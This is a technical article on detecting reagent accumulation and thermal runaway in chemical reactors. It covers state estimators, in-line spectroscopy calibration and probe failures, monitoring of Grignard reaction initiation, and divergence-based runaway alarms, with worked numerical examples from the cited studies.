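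The direction of the correction also comes from the model. The algorithm raised its estimate of the remaining reagent because, in the model, extra heat means that more reagent is present. If the extra heat instead came from a catalyst that was more active than expected, more reagent had already been used up, and the estimate should have gone down.

### Nonlinear reactions

The Kalman filter is the best estimator when the model is linear, the noise follows a normal distribution and the state has no physical limits. Reactions aren't linear, because their rates rise steeply with temperature, and their states have limits, because a concentration can't be negative. The extended Kalman filter predicts the state with the full nonlinear model but uses a straight-line approximation to calculate how errors spread. For a rate that doubles every 10 K, a straight line predicts a 2.4-fold increase over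 20 K instead of a fourfold one, so the filter can underestimate the uncertainty.

An extended Kalman filter can also settle on a wrong answer when its model is correct. In *A Critical Evaluation of Extended Kalman Filtering and Moving Horizon Estimation*, Haseltine and Rawlings (2003) simulated a closed vessel containing three reacting gases, where the only sensor measured total pressure. Starting from a poor guess, the filter settled on a concentration of 1.145 for one gas, instead of the true 0.675, and on negative concentrations for the other two. Pressure depends on the sum of the three concentrations, and the estimated sum was within 1% of the true one, so the pressure reading gave almost no sign of the error. Replacing negative values with zero eventually corrected the estimates, but only after the predicted pressure had risen to about a thousand times the measured pressure.

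Moving-horizon estimation looks for the course of events that best fits all readings in a recent window, subject to limits such as non-negative concentrations. With a window of 11 readings, it converged quickly in the same case. In another example, it started from an even worse guess and failed until Haseltine and Rawlings added an upper limit on the concentrations. A looser limit worked only with a longer window. If its software restarted halfway through a dose, a laboratory estimator that assumed an empty vessel would start from a poor guess, so it should reload the pump log instead.

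The window also suits delayed results. Schei explains that a moving-horizon estimator can insert a laboratory analysis at the time of sampling. The 2.3-minute-old NMR result would correct the estimate for that earlier time, and the model would carry the correction forward to the present.

### Running several reaction models at once

When the chemistry itself is uncertain, software can run one estimator for each plausible reaction scheme. After each reading, Bayes' theorem updates the probability of each scheme:

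new probability ∝ old probability × likelihood of the latest residual

The models whose predictions come closest to the measurements gain probability, and the others lose it. Nomen, Sempere and colleagues (2005), in *Implementation of Multi-Kalman Filter to detect Runaway Situations and Recover Control*, tested this on simulated data from a reactor with two parallel reactions. One estimator correctly assumed parallel reactions, and the other assumed consecutive ones. Both estimated the temperature well, but the second got the composition wrong. The correct scheme reached a probability of 76% early in the run and almost 100% soon afterwards, at about the time the runaway alarm based on its estimates first went off. The simulated measurements included composition, so the test is not evidence that temperature alone would have been enough to identify the correct scheme.

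Timing also matters, because the fast and slow versions of the example reactor are harder to tell apart later. Five minutes into the dose, the fast version releases 16.6 W and the slow one 3.0 W, so an estimator can identify the right version almost immediately from heat-flow readings with an error of 2 W. By the end, they release 16.7 W and 14.4 W. If the estimator started only then, with equal probabilities, a single reading of 14.4 W would raise the probability of the slow version to only 65%.

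The probabilities compare only the models on the list. If the catalyst were inactive and the reaction released no heat, the same calculation at the end of the dose would give the slow model a probability of 99.98%, although the reading would be seven standard deviations from that model's prediction. Updating the slow model with this reading would then lower its estimate of the unreacted reagent to account for the missing heat. A multiple-model estimator therefore needs a separate test of whether its best model fits the readings.

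When two answers remain plausible, their average can be misleading. If the vessel contains either 0.01 or 0.2 mol, an estimate of 0.1 mol is wrong in either case. Clevenger, Akundi and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Informed Dynamic Risk Control of Safety-Critical Reaction Processes*, propose a point-mass filter, which can represent both answers because it gives a probability to each point on a grid of possible states. A moving-horizon estimator then supplies a set of possible errors to a controller that limits risk. The conference abstract describes the design as practical for batch and continuous reactors but reports no accuracy figures.

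### Estimators on industrial reactors

Estimators have worked better in industry than their failures in simulation might suggest. Schei, who worked for the control company Cybernetica, describes one on a 140 m³ reactor making PVC. Every 15 s it used the temperatures of the reactor contents, the water leaving the jacket and the water leaving the condenser to update three correction factors, one for the reaction rate and one each for heat removal through the jacket and the condenser. The two water temperatures let the estimator distinguish a slow reaction from poor heat transfer. Plots show the estimated factors for 50 consecutive batches but include no independent measurement of conversion, so they are better evidence of reliable operation than of accuracy.

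A second installation, on a 68 m³ resin reactor, updated each parameter only while the readings could determine it. For example, the software stopped estimating the coil's heat transfer coefficient when the cooling valve was closed. A laboratory filter could easily follow the same rule. Without it, noise can push the estimate of an unobservable parameter to an arbitrary value, which the filter would then use when cooling resumed.

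A heat measurement adds little when the model is more accurate than the heat balance. Suppose the model predicts the accumulation in the example reactor, expressed as potential warming, to within 2 K, and the heat balance measures it to within 8 K, which is about the error a wrong wall coefficient would cause. If the errors are independent, the best combination of the two is accurate to within 1.94 K, a 3% improvement over the model alone. Heat-flow estimates also reuse temperatures that the estimator already has, so part of their information isn't new.

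Heat measurements are still useful for safety, most of all in a batch where the model fails, such as one with a dead catalyst. A comparison on normal batches would not show that benefit, and tuning on them can even suppress it. With the uncertainties above, for example, the best weight for the heat balance is 6%. If the catalyst died and the model missed 50 K of accumulation, one update would correct only 3 K of the error.

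Wrong constants in a filter can let a reactor overheat, as simulations by Zhou and Matias show. Their simulated industrial polymerisation reactor released 20% more heat than expected, and its wall transferred 20% less heat per kelvin. One predictive controller used an extended Kalman filter with the constants for heat release and heat transfer fixed at their expected values, and the reactor reached its 100 °C trip temperature in all ten runs. A second version of the controller estimated both constants during the batch, and all ten runs finished within the temperature limits. In a separate check, its estimates were within 0.1% of the true values. It could distinguish heat release from heat transfer because its model included the jacket's energy balance.

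In the failed runs, both the estimator and the controller's forecasts used the wrong constants, so poor estimation was not the only cause of failure. A simpler controller with no estimator, which reduced the feed when demand for cooling approached the limit, also completed every run. Keeping the temperature steady therefore does not always require an estimate of the accumulation, but predicting what would happen if the cooling failed does.

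### How an estimator becomes confidently wrong

In half of the ten adverse runs, Zhou and Matias also added a gel effect, in which a polymerisation speeds up as the mixture thickens. The estimator's model didn't include this effect, but its temperature estimates were still accurate to 0.009 K, the same as without the gel effect, because the adjustable constants could compensate for the omission. The batches stayed within their limits, but the temperature fit didn't reveal that the model was incomplete.

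Adjustable terms of this kind are hard to avoid. *State estimation for semi-batch polymerization reactors*, which tested the extended Kalman filter on the production of synthetic rubber, found that estimates stay biased unless the estimator includes extra states for disturbances or model errors. The extra states let the predictions match the readings again, but they can match even if the algorithm has assigned the error to the wrong cause.

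The stated uncertainty gives little protection against errors in the model. In the standard Kalman filter, the variance depends on the assumed noise and the model, not on how well the predictions have matched the readings. If the amount of reagent stayed constant, 100 readings like the one in the worked update would reduce the standard deviation from 0.03 to 0.003 mol, even if the model's reaction rate were wrong by half. Designers can widen the stated uncertainty by adding noise to the model, but they have to choose how much.

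Residuals are a better check, especially when software examines them as a series. If the model is right, they should average zero, have the expected size and show no pattern over time. A single heat-flow residual of 1.2 W is unremarkable when the standard deviation is 2 W. An average of 1.2 W over 25 independent readings is three standard deviations from zero, and indicates a bias that would add up to 3.6 kJ over the dose. Ten residuals in a row would have the same sign by chance about once in 500 sequences. A slow wave in the residuals often means that the model leaves out a process with its own time scale, such as heat storage in the vessel wall.

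An estimator that adjusts its own constants can keep the residuals small, so the filter should monitor the constants too. If the estimated wall coefficient falls from 5 to 4 W/K within two minutes while the stirrer runs normally, fouling is an unlikely cause. A change in the reaction is more likely.

Some methods design residuals to be unaffected by a known weakness in the model. *Design of Linear Residual Generators for Combined Fault Detection and Estimation* (2025) considers the oxidation of a pyridine compound with hydrogen peroxide, which is strongly exothermic. It treats uncertainty in the reaction rate as a disturbance and constructs residuals that respond to a fault in the composition analyser or the coolant supply but not to that disturbance. This prevents an error in the rate from being mistaken for a fault, but a filter would need other residuals to detect that error.

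A measurement gives stronger evidence about an estimate if the estimator hasn't been fitted to it. The coolant balance can provide this evidence if the software leaves it out of the estimate and only compares the two results. The total heat released provides another check, which comes too late for the current batch but can be used to correct the next. Once dosing has ended and the reaction has finished, the total should be 50 kJ. A total of 58 kJ would suggest that the wall coefficient is about 16% too high or that an additional reaction occurred.

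Even these checks can miss a reaction that isn't in the model. Suppose the intended reaction slows until it releases 13.3 W, while an unmodelled decomposition supplies another 3.3 W. The total is the expected 16.7 W, so the heat-flow residuals are zero, the coolant balance agrees, and a jacket test gives the correct wall coefficient. The filter calculates that the reaction is keeping up with the pump, but the reagent that should have formed product is either accumulating or decomposing. Only measuring the mixture's composition would reveal this.

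## When can a filter rely on in-line spectroscopy?

A spectrometer can measure unreacted reagent directly, which thermometers and flow meters can't. An in-line instrument has its probe or flow cell in the reaction mixture, while an online instrument draws off a small stream. Both record light or a radio signal, which software must convert into a concentration.

### From spectrum to concentration

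Infrared, near-infrared and ultraviolet-visible instruments measure how much light a mixture absorbs at each wavelength. The Beer–Lambert law relates this to concentration:

A = ε × l × c

In the Beer–Lambert law, A = εlc, A is the absorbance, ε is how strongly the substance absorbs at that wavelength, l is the distance the light travels through the liquid, and c is the concentration. A Raman instrument shines a laser into the mixture and records the small part of the light that molecules scatter at different wavelengths from the laser's. The intensity of this scattered light is proportional to the number of molecules if the laser power and geometry stay constant.

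NMR instruments detect radio signals from atomic nuclei in a magnetic field. The area of a peak is proportional to the number of nuclei producing it, so one conversion factor works for every substance. Kern, Wander and colleagues (2019), in *Flexible automation with compact NMR spectroscopy for continuous production of pharmaceuticals*, determined that factor from a single solution of known concentration. Their software then fitted each spectrum as a sum of the spectra of the pure substances.

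Optical instruments usually need a larger calibration. Cervera Padrell, Nielsen and colleagues (2012) describe one in *Monitoring and Control of a Continuous Grignard Reaction* for a ketone, a starting material for making a drug. They recorded 28 near-infrared spectra in three experiments and measured the same samples by liquid chromatography. They then used a method called partial least squares to find a few patterns in the spectra that varied with the ketone concentration.

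The three experiments had different amounts of product in the mixture. In an ordinary run the ketone falls as the product rises, so a model trained on such runs could learn to infer the ketone from the product's stronger signal. That model would fail if a side reaction changed the relationship between the two.

Only a separate experiment gives a fair estimate of a model's error in later use, because a model with too many patterns fits the noise in its calibration samples. One version with six patterns had an error of 2.7 g/L when the team tested it on calibration samples left out one at a time. In a fourth experiment, its error was 30 g/L, more than half the calibrated range. The version the team preferred used three patterns and had errors of 4.2 and 3.2 g/L in the same two tests.

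Every calibration model assumes that the mixture contains only substances represented in the calibration, that their signals add up in proportion to their concentrations, and that the temperature and optics have not changed since calibration.

### Speed and sensitivity

The five methods differ in how long they take to give a usable result and in what disturbs that result. In *High-Productivity Single-Pass Electrochemical Birch Reduction of Naphthalenes*, the infrared and Raman instruments each recorded a spectrum every 10 s, but each final spectrum was an average of 10 infrared or 15 Raman spectra, so the interval between spectra can understate the time needed for a usable result. Prasad, Crouse and colleagues (2023) measured errors in simulated nuclear waste containing up to 23% solids in *Quantifying Dense Multicomponent Slurries with In-Line ATR-FTIR and Raman Spectroscopies*. *Realising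 the ambivalent nature of H2O2 in oxidation catalysis* gives a typical working range for ultraviolet-visible spectroscopy.

| Method | Time per result | Reported error or range | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared | 100 s, after averaging | 6–20 mmol per kg of solvent, dissolved salts (Prasad and colleagues) | A coating on the probe |
| Near-infrared | 10 s | 3.2 g/L, or 13 mmol/L (Cervera Padrell and colleagues) | Broad, overlapping bands |
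| Raman | 150 s, after averaging | 4–17 g per kg of solvent, suspended solids (Prasad and colleagues) | Weak signal, fluorescence, solids |
| Ultraviolet-visible | Often a second or less | Works at about 0.01–10 mmol/L | Many substances don't absorb |
| Benchtop NMR | 15 s | 5–16 mmol/L (Kern and colleagues) | Overlapping peaks; liquid must travel to the magnet |

These results come from particular mixtures and are not general detection limits, but they are accurate enough for assessing a heat hazard. If the contents of the example reactor fill 0.6 L, an error of 10 mmol/L is 6 mmol of reagent, or 0.6 K of potential warming. This is far less than the 7.5 K error that a small temperature offset caused in the heat balance. Ultraviolet-visible spectroscopy is less suitable here because the 0.2 mol limit on unreacted reagent is 330 mmol/L, over thirty times the top of the method's usual range.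 Measuring that concentration would require a very short light path or a diluted sample.

### A reaction that may start late

A Grignard reagent forms when an organic halide, a carbon compound containing chlorine, bromine or iodine, reacts with magnesium metal in an ether. The reaction needs a clean metal surface and may be slow to start. If the pump keeps adding halide during the delay, the halide accumulates and can react violently once the reaction begins. The American Chemical Society's *Grignard Reaction* (2025) calls for an explicit initiation plan in any large-scale procedure. It also suggests considering magnesium–halogen exchange, an alternative route that is often easier to control.

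The usual plan is to add less than 10% of the halide, heat the mixture to boiling and wait for a temperature rise. But a boiling mixture hardly gets hotter when the reaction starts, because the extra heat produces vapour.

am Ende, Clifford and colleagues (1999), in *Preparation of Grignard Reagents*, replaced the temperature signal with an infrared probe. Their procedure adds about 5% of the halide and waits until its absorbance falls, which indicates that the reaction is consuming it. Only then does the pump deliver the rest, and it stops if the halide signal shows that the reaction has stalled. Mettler-Toledo's *Progression of a Grignard Reaction* (2017), a summary by a company that sells such probes, gives the details of one run. The first 5% went in over three minutes, and the instrument recorded a spectrum every minute for half an hour. It followed one band for the halide and another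 for the Grignard reagent. One successful run demonstrates that the probe can detect initiation, but not how often it would report it wrongly.

Wiss and co-workers later used near-infrared spectroscopy to monitor Grignard formation in batches in 2005, and used the measurements to control it in 2006, according to Cervera Padrell and colleagues. Wong, Singh and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly tried infrared, near-infrared and Raman instruments and had difficulties with each during scale-up, as they describe in *Understanding the Impact of Magnesium to Grignard Reaction Kinetic through on-Line Monitoring*.

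In the example reactor, a 5% portion would be 25 mmol, enough for 2.5 K of warming. If the reaction stalled later, the pump would raise the reagent concentration by 17 mmol/L every minute. With an error of 10 mmol/L, the concentration would rise by three times the error in just under two minutes. If the next spectrum took another minute, the filter could stop the pump after about 30 mmol had accumulated, enough for 3 K of warming. Real Grignard formation usually releases more heat per mole than the example reaction, so the first portion might have to be smaller.

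### NMR feedback in the Chemputer

In *Standardization and Control of Grignard Reactions in a Universal Chemical Synthesis Machine*, Bornemann‐Pfeiffer, Wolf and colleagues (2021) connected a benchtop NMR spectrometer to the Chemputer, the synthesis robot that later received the seven-sensor upgrade. The robot made three Grignard reagents and reacted each with benzaldehyde to form an alcohol. The spectrometer measured continuously, and software used each series of spectra to calculate how fast the concentration of a substance was changing and the ratio between two substances.

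The robot compared these quantities with fixed thresholds to make three decisions:

- whether the Grignard reaction had started
- whether to add another small portion of halide, which it did until the Grignard reagent formed too slowly
- when to stop adding benzaldehyde, based on the ratio of Grignard reagent to solvent

Adding the halide in portions, each after the heat from the last had subsided, kept the temperature almost constant.

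Solids are a particular problem in this reaction. Particles scatter light, so optical methods often fail, but NMR avoids this scattering because it uses radio waves. The solids still degraded the NMR spectra, though the software could evaluate them throughout the synthesis. The team noted that they would need to do further work on handling suspensions and keeping out air and moisture during sampling before extending the method to other reactions.

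| Product | Fixed 15-minute wait: purity, yield | NMR feedback: purity, yield | Initiation time with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diphenylmethanol | 61%, 51% | 83%, 83% | 8 min |
| 1,2-Diphenylethanol | 85%, 74% | 89%, 65% | 3 min |
| 1,3-Diphenylpropan-1-ol, first run | 91%, 84% | 83%, 88% | 7 min |
| Same, second run | – | 92%, 87% | 26 min |

Feedback clearly improved the first synthesis, but the other two gave mixed results, and each had only one uncontrolled run for comparison. In four further runs with only 60% of the magnesium, the robot adjusted the benzaldehyde dose to the amount of Grignard reagent present, using 17–32 mL instead of the 39–50 mL it used with the full amount of magnesium.

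For a safety filter, the initiation times are more informative than the yields. They ranged from 3 to 26 minutes and differed almost fourfold between two runs of the same synthesis. In the slowest run, a program with a fixed 15-minute wait would have started adding more halide 11 minutes too early. Bornemann‐Pfeiffer and colleagues designed the system to improve synthesis, and they don't report how often it missed an initiation or detected a false one.

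### What goes wrong at the probe

The usual infrared probe measures only a thin layer of liquid touching its tip, about 2 µm deep in Prasad and colleagues' experiments. Silicates from the slurry settled on the tip, and the team had to clean it before each measurement, which a filter can't do during an exotherm. If a film of product covered the tip in a Grignard reaction, the halide signal would fade just as it does when the reaction starts. The solvent's infrared bands offer a partial check, because they should stay nearly constant but would also fade if a film displaced the liquid.

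The Raman probe measured about 200 µm into the slurry, and the team saw no fouling on it, but suspended solids weakened its signal. Its peak for dissolved nitrate shrank as the team added silica, while the infrared probe's nitrate signal stayed steady. A filter using the Raman peak alone would have underestimated the dissolved nitrate. Bubbles can have a similar effect by displacing liquid from the light path, which makes a boiling mixture difficult to measure. *Raman-guided sample subset selection for cost-efficient offline calibration in bioprocesses* lists bubbles, turbidity and deposits on the probe window among possible causes of variation in its spectra.

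Online instruments avoid some of these problems but add a sampling line, which can clog. Kern and colleagues put filters with 90 and 60 µm openings ahead of their NMR and near-infrared instruments because particles tended to block the 1 mm tubing. If the line blocks, the old liquid stays in the flow cell and the spectrometer keeps producing clean new spectra of it, with correct timestamps. A flow sensor on the sampling line would detect the blockage.

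Temperature also changes the spectrum. Bands shift and change width as a liquid warms, and the liquid expands, which lowers the concentration slightly even if nothing reacts. A model calibrated only at 50 °C is therefore least reliable when the contents are overheating. *Continuous crystallization of pharmaceutical compounds in mixed suspension mixed product removal systems* addresses this with calibration samples that cover the full range of temperatures, concentrations and solvent compositions.

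Overlapping signals can hide a substance completely. Sulfate and borate have infrared bands in the same region, and for one of Prasad and colleagues' samples, which contained little of either, the model predicted no sulfate. A filter could miss a reactive intermediate at low concentration in the same way.

### Two checks on a calibration model

Software can check in two standard ways whether a new spectrum resembles those used for calibration. The first is to measure the distance within the model, which is how far the predicted composition, or the pattern scores used to calculate it, lies from the centre of the calibration samples. This distance is large when the model has to extrapolate. The second is to measure the spectral residual, the part of the spectrum that the model can't reproduce from the substances and patterns in its calibration. The residual is large when something else contributes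 to the signal.

Suppose a filter monitors the slow version of the example reactor at three wavelengths, A, B and C. The reagent absorbs at A and C and the product at B and C, in each case with an absorbance of 1 per mol/L. At the end of dosing, the 0.6 L of liquid contains 0.36 mol/L of unreacted reagent and 0.47 mol/L of product. A strongly absorbing by-product, absent from the calibration, adds 0.12 to the absorbance at B.

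| Wavelength | Measured | Best fit | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (reagent) | 0.36 | 0.32 | +0.04 |
| B (product) | 0.59 | 0.55 | +0.04 |
| C (both) | 0.83 | 0.87 | −0.04 |

The best fit gives 0.32 mol/L of reagent and 0.55 mol/L of product. The reagent figure corresponds to 0.192 mol of unreacted reagent, or 19.2 K of potential warming. This estimate is just inside the 20 K margin, but the true value is 21.6 K, which exceeds it.

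The distance check finds nothing wrong. If the calibration samples averaged 0.25 mol/L of reagent and 0.45 mol/L of product, with standard deviations of 0.15 and 0.20 and no correlation, the squared distance is

(0.07/0.15)² + (0.10/0.20)² = 0.47

A common limit is about 6, which 95% of normal samples would pass. The squared residuals add up to 0.0048, about twelve times the corresponding limit of 0.0004 for measurement noise of 0.01 at each wavelength. The filter should reject the predicted 19.2 K even though it looks ordinary.

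Cervera Padrell and colleagues saw the same thing in a real reactor. Their residual was high for the first two minutes, when the flow cell contained only solvent, and then stayed low. It rose again after about 55 minutes, when excess Grignard reagent reached the cell. The ketone concentration alone would have suggested that the reaction had succeeded, because it would have been near zero. The excess was hazardous because the next step mixes the liquid with acidic water, which reacts with Grignard reagent to release heat and propene gas.

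A small residual doesn't prove that the mixture contains only known substances. If the by-product absorbed equally at B and C, its spectrum would match the product's exactly and leave no residual. Real spectra cover hundreds of wavelengths, so exact matches are rarer, but molecules with the same chemical groups can have nearly identical spectra. *Safe-SDL* describes a similar problem in an incident where a mass spectrometer couldn't distinguish isomers.

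A reading can fail the distance check because a stalled reaction has pushed the reagent concentration above anything in the calibration set. If the filter discarded that reading as invalid and kept the previous one, it would miss the stall it should detect. An out-of-range reading should stop the feed until someone explains it.

### Moving and maintaining a model

A calibration model is specific to the instrument that produced its data, because a second spectrometer, or the same one after a repair, may have a slightly different wavelength scale or sensitivity. *Validating Spectral Quality Measures as Proxies for Task Performance* (2026), a paper on Raman spectra, cites several ways to transfer a model between instruments, including matching the wavelength scales of two spectrometers and adapting a neural network by training a small set of added parameters. The paper itself disturbs spectra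 in controlled ways to test whether common measures of spectral quality predict how well a model performs its task. A filter needs the same kind of evidence, since a clean-looking spectrum can still give a wrong concentration.

Drift is simpler to correct. Technicians periodically compare predictions with laboratory analyses and adjust the offset and slope. Cervera Padrell and colleagues cut the error in their validation run from 3.2 to 1.4 g/L this way, but they calculated the correction from the same samples they used to test it. They also suspected that a pipette used in the reference analysis caused much of the slope error. A correction can therefore introduce laboratory error into a sound model.

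*Continuous crystallization of pharmaceutical compounds* accepted a calibration only if its error in independent samples was below 5% of the concentration range and its bias did not depend on concentration. The uncorrected ketone model would narrowly fail, with an error of about 6% and a slope of 1.11. For the example reactor, with a concentration range of 0 to 0.83 mol/L, a 5% error would be 25 mmol of reagent, which could warm the mixture by 2.5 K and would be acceptable against a 20 K margin.

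Newer algorithms are mostly designed to improve average accuracy. *Determining Concentration from Raman Spectroscopy with Manifold Learning and Y-shaped Conformal Autoencoders* (2026) reports that its neural networks predicted concentrations better than partial least squares on two datasets, one from a polymerisation and one from citric acid solutions. Conformal autoencoders are unrelated to conformal prediction, a method for calculating error intervals. A filter would still need a separate error bound for each reading, as well as the two checks.

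### Decisions a spectrum can support

Evidence that reagent is accumulating is enough on its own to stop the feed, and so is a spectrum that fails either check. If the spectrum is wrong, stopping usually just causes a delay. The Chemputer's rule has this advantage because slow formation of Grignard reagent may mean that the magnesium is used up or that the reaction has stalled, and the robot should add no more halide in either case.

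Restarting the feed requires stronger evidence, since a film, a bubble or a blocked line can make the halide appear to have reacted. A rising signal from the Grignard reagent helps, but it comes from the same probe, so heat is a better second source. If the first 25 mmol in the example reactor reacted over five minutes, the reaction would release heat at about 8 W, four times the 2 W error assumed earlier for the heat-flow estimate.

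Kryk, Hessel and Schmitt (2007), in *Improvement of process safety and efficiency of Grignard reactions by real-time monitoring*, tested heat and mass balances for monitoring these reactions in a small pilot plant. Their software detects the start of the reaction, estimates the accumulated halide and calculates the temperature and pressure that a runaway could reach. In *Safety-oriented on-line monitoring of Grignard reactions* (2008), they recommend using a pressurised vessel instead of a boiling mixture, which makes the calculation considerably more accurate. They developed the balance method to avoid "fragile and expensive" analysers, but it also complements spectroscopy, because a fouled reactor wall distorts only the heat balance and a film on the probe distorts only the spectrum. Some runaway detectors combine absorbance with temperature.

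A second spectrometer adds less protection if it shares a sample line or calibration with the first. Most complex analysers don't yet meet the reliability standards for safety functions, but Kern and colleagues suggest that near-infrared and NMR instruments might be more acceptable if used together. In their plant, however, both instruments took liquid from the same filtered side stream, and the team calibrated the near-infrared model with the NMR results. A blocked filter or a wrong NMR conversion factor would affect both instruments, and their readings would still agree.

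Declaring a reaction finished is the hardest decision to base on a spectrum, because it relies on the absence of a signal. Sensitivity matters most when product quality depends on a narrow end point. *Real-Time Monitoring of a Sol–Gel Reaction for Polysilane Production* describes a reaction that operators must stop at 95–97% completion. In the example reactor, a window of that width would span only 17 mmol/L, close to the error of the instruments in the table. For safety, the greater danger is unreacted reagent where the probe can't detect it, such as in a separate layer or beneath settled solids.

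Before allowing the next step, a filter should therefore check that the product accounts for the reagent the pump delivered, that heat release has stopped, and that the total heat is close to the expected 50 kJ. If the next step adds water to a Grignard mixture, the filter should wait for a laboratory analysis of a well-mixed sample.

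## Can temperature trends give early warning of a runaway?

Spectroscopy needs a calibration for each mixture, but almost every reactor has a thermometer. Several detectors are designed to identify a runaway from changes in the temperature reading, and they can often give an alarm before the temperature reaches a fixed limit. However, they can only detect a runaway that has begun. They cannot detect accumulated reagent while cooling keeps the temperature flat, because the reading shows no trend.

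### Why a fixed alarm comes late

A fixed temperature alarm has to be set above every temperature the procedure reaches on purpose. Suppose the example reactor's recipe ends with an hour at 65 °C, so the alarm is set at 66 °C. When the stirrer restarts with 0.3 mol of accumulated reagent in the vessel, the contents pass 66 °C after 28 s and the 70 °C limit 8 s later, but the jacket needs 30 s to become fully cold.

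A filter could lower the alarm to 52 °C during dosing and gain 24 s, but small harmless disturbances would then trigger it. It could instead use an alarm on the slope, dT/dt, though the usual problem is that deliberate heating can also trigger this alarm. A slope limit of 0.01 K/s would catch the restart almost at once, because the contents warm at 0.5 K/s, but a 10 W calibration heater would also reach that limit.

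### Testing whether the warming accelerates

Hub and Jones proposed a stricter test in 1986, which Molga and Lewak (2012), in *Numerical and Experimental Comparison of On-Line Methods for Detection of Thermal Runaway*, describe as two conditions that must hold together:

d²T/dt² > 0 and d(T − Tⱼ)/dt > 0

The first condition means the warming is speeding up. The second means the contents are getting hotter relative to the jacket, so the jacket is not the cause. The test requires no knowledge of the reaction, but it assumes a constant wall area and heat transfer coefficient. Molga and Lewak therefore restrict it to batch reactors, which receive all their reagents at the start.

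Its weakness is noise, which the second differentiation amplifies further. The table shows the benefits and drawbacks of a longer window of readings during the restart in the example reactor, with one reading per second and random noise of 0.1 K. The acceleration comes from fitting a curve to the readings taken since the restart.

| Window | Acceleration relative to its noise | True temperature when the window is full |
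|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 0.8 | 55 °C |
| 20 s | 4 | 61 °C |
| 30 s | 7 | 67 °C |

With a 10 s window, the acceleration is smaller than its noise. A 20 s window gives a fairly clear result and leaves 16 s before the limit, and a 30 s window leaves 6 s. Sensor lag would shorten both of these margins. Because the reagent is running out, the acceleration stops after about 22 s, while the contents are still warming.

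Detecting the acceleration of a slow runaway requires a much longer window. If the coolant fails at the end of dosing in the slow version of the reactor, the contents warm at 0.014 K/s, and that rate rises by only a tenth over the next eight minutes. Detecting that rise would take about seven minutes of readings, but a slope limit of 0.01 K/s, applied to a 30 s window, would detect the warming in about 20 s. A filter could therefore run both a short and a long window, and keep the simple slope alarm as well.

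### What divergence measures

The temperature and the amount of unreacted reagent together describe the example reactor's state, and a reaction traces a path through the possible combinations. Imagine a small patch of slightly different states around the true one. In a well-controlled reactor the patch shrinks as it moves, because cooling and the consumption of reagent reduce small differences. In a runaway, a slightly warmer start leads to a much hotter reactor, and the patch grows. The divergence is the patch's relative growth rate:

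div = (dV/dt) / V

where V is the patch's area, or its volume when the state has more than two variables. The heat and reagent balances give the same quantity as a sum of two sensitivities, which are the effect of temperature on its own rate of change and the effect of the reagent on its own. For the example reactor, with a rate that doubles every 10 K, the sum is

div = 0.069 × Q/C − UA/C − k

where k is the fraction of the reagent that reacts each second. In normal operation the fast reactor has a divergence of −0.02 per second. Just after the stirrer restarts, the reaction releases 500 W and the divergence is +0.013 per second. In the slow reactor with 0.216 mol of unreacted reagent and working coolant, it is −0.005 per second, although a cooling failure would take that reactor past its limit.

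This formula requires a model, but Strozzi, Zaldívar and colleagues (1999), in *On-Line runaway detection in batch reactors using chaos theory techniques*, calculated the divergence without one, from simulated temperatures alone. They proposed an alarm when the divergence becomes positive along part of the reaction path. The amount of unreacted reagent affects how fast the temperature changes, so the present temperature and a delayed copy of it together carry information about both the temperature and the reagent. Plotting these two temperatures against each other gives a distorted version of the true path, and the test for expansion still works on it.

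A simple two-dimensional version of the calculation has five steps:

1. Record the temperature at equal intervals, for example 50.0, 50.5, 51.2 and 52.2 °C.
2. Calculate the change over each interval: 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0 K.
3. Multiply each change by the one before it, which gives 0.35 and 0.70. These are the areas between neighbouring points on the reconstructed path.
4. Subtract the earlier area from the later one. The result, +0.35, is positive, so the path is expanding.
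5. Raise an alarm if the result stays above a threshold for a set time.

A steady ramp of 0.5 K per interval gives equal areas and no alarm, and heating that levels off gives shrinking areas. But cooling that speeds up, with changes of −0.5, −0.7 and −1.0 K, gives the same +0.35 increase in area as the runaway, so a practical detector also has to check that the temperature is rising.

The threshold and the waiting time reduce false alarms. For one laboratory calorimeter, Molga and Lewak cite a threshold of 0.004 and a wait of 30 s. In the example reactor, a 30 s wait would delay the alarm until the contents reached 67 °C.

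### The AWARD trials

The European research project AWARD (2001–2005) turned the divergence test into a commercial detector. *Prevention, Detection and Mitigation of Runaway Reactions*, by Cusco, Zaldívar Comenges and colleagues, reports results at several scales.

| Trial | Result |
|---|---|
| 2-litre calorimeter | Alarm about 60 s before a slope alarm set at 0.01 K/s |
| 2,500-litre test reactor | Alarm about 10 min before a slope alarm |
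| About 166 batches at two factories | No false alarms |
| A factory batch that suddenly accelerated | Alarm 25 min before the record ended |

In a separate pilot plant, the algorithm distinguished two clear runaways from a slow reaction close to runaway conditions. The project's account doesn't say how many runaways were tested or missed overall, so it doesn't establish a detection rate. The factory result of 166 batches without a false alarm also doesn't rule out a false-alarm rate of 1.8% per batch, because a detector with that rate would have a 5% chance of producing the same result. At that rate, a laboratory running ten reactions a day would have about one false alarm a week.

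Earlier versions produced false alarms. Maschio (2004), in *Application of an Early Warning Detection System to batch and semi-batch polymerization*, compared two algorithms in factory trials, and one of them gave false alarms when an operator opened the jacket valve by hand. The project later removed the jacket temperature from the calculation because it did not always follow events inside the reactor. At one plant, for instance, the coolant was also used for other purposes.

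In *Investigation of Thermal Runaway in Semibatch Chemical Reactors* (2012), Ampelli and Maschio tested the detector by deliberately causing failures during a polymerisation in a 2-litre vessel with three thermometers. In one run they stopped the stirrer for 15 minutes, and the reaction almost stopped. When they restarted the stirrer, the reaction resumed faster than normal and the detector gave an alarm immediately. The top thermometer gave the strongest signal, possibly because monomer had collected at the surface. The alarm came after the monomer had accumulated. With a stirrer-speed reading, the feed could have been stopped 15 minutes earlier.

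In these experiments, the divergence signal rose and fell much as the plain temperature slope did, but with a wider gap between safe and unsafe runs. The wider gap is partly due to arithmetic, because doubling every temperature change quadruples the area in the two-dimensional version. The same scaling also amplifies noise and harmless disturbances, so a wider gap in a few runs doesn't guarantee fewer false alarms.

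### Adding a light probe

In *An Integrated Approach for the Early Detection of Runaway Reactions*, Ampelli, Casson and Maschio (2013) added a composition measurement to the divergence calculation. They poured acetic anhydride all at once into methanol and sulfuric acid at 10 °C in a half-litre glass reactor. An ultraviolet-visible probe tracked the anhydride's absorbance, and software used this to calculate the fraction that had reacted.

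Mixing the two liquids absorbs heat, so the temperature first fell by about 3 °C even though the reaction had already started. It then climbed to almost 50 °C. The temperature-only calculation gave its first warning after about 25 s, and the version with the probe gave one after about 10 s.

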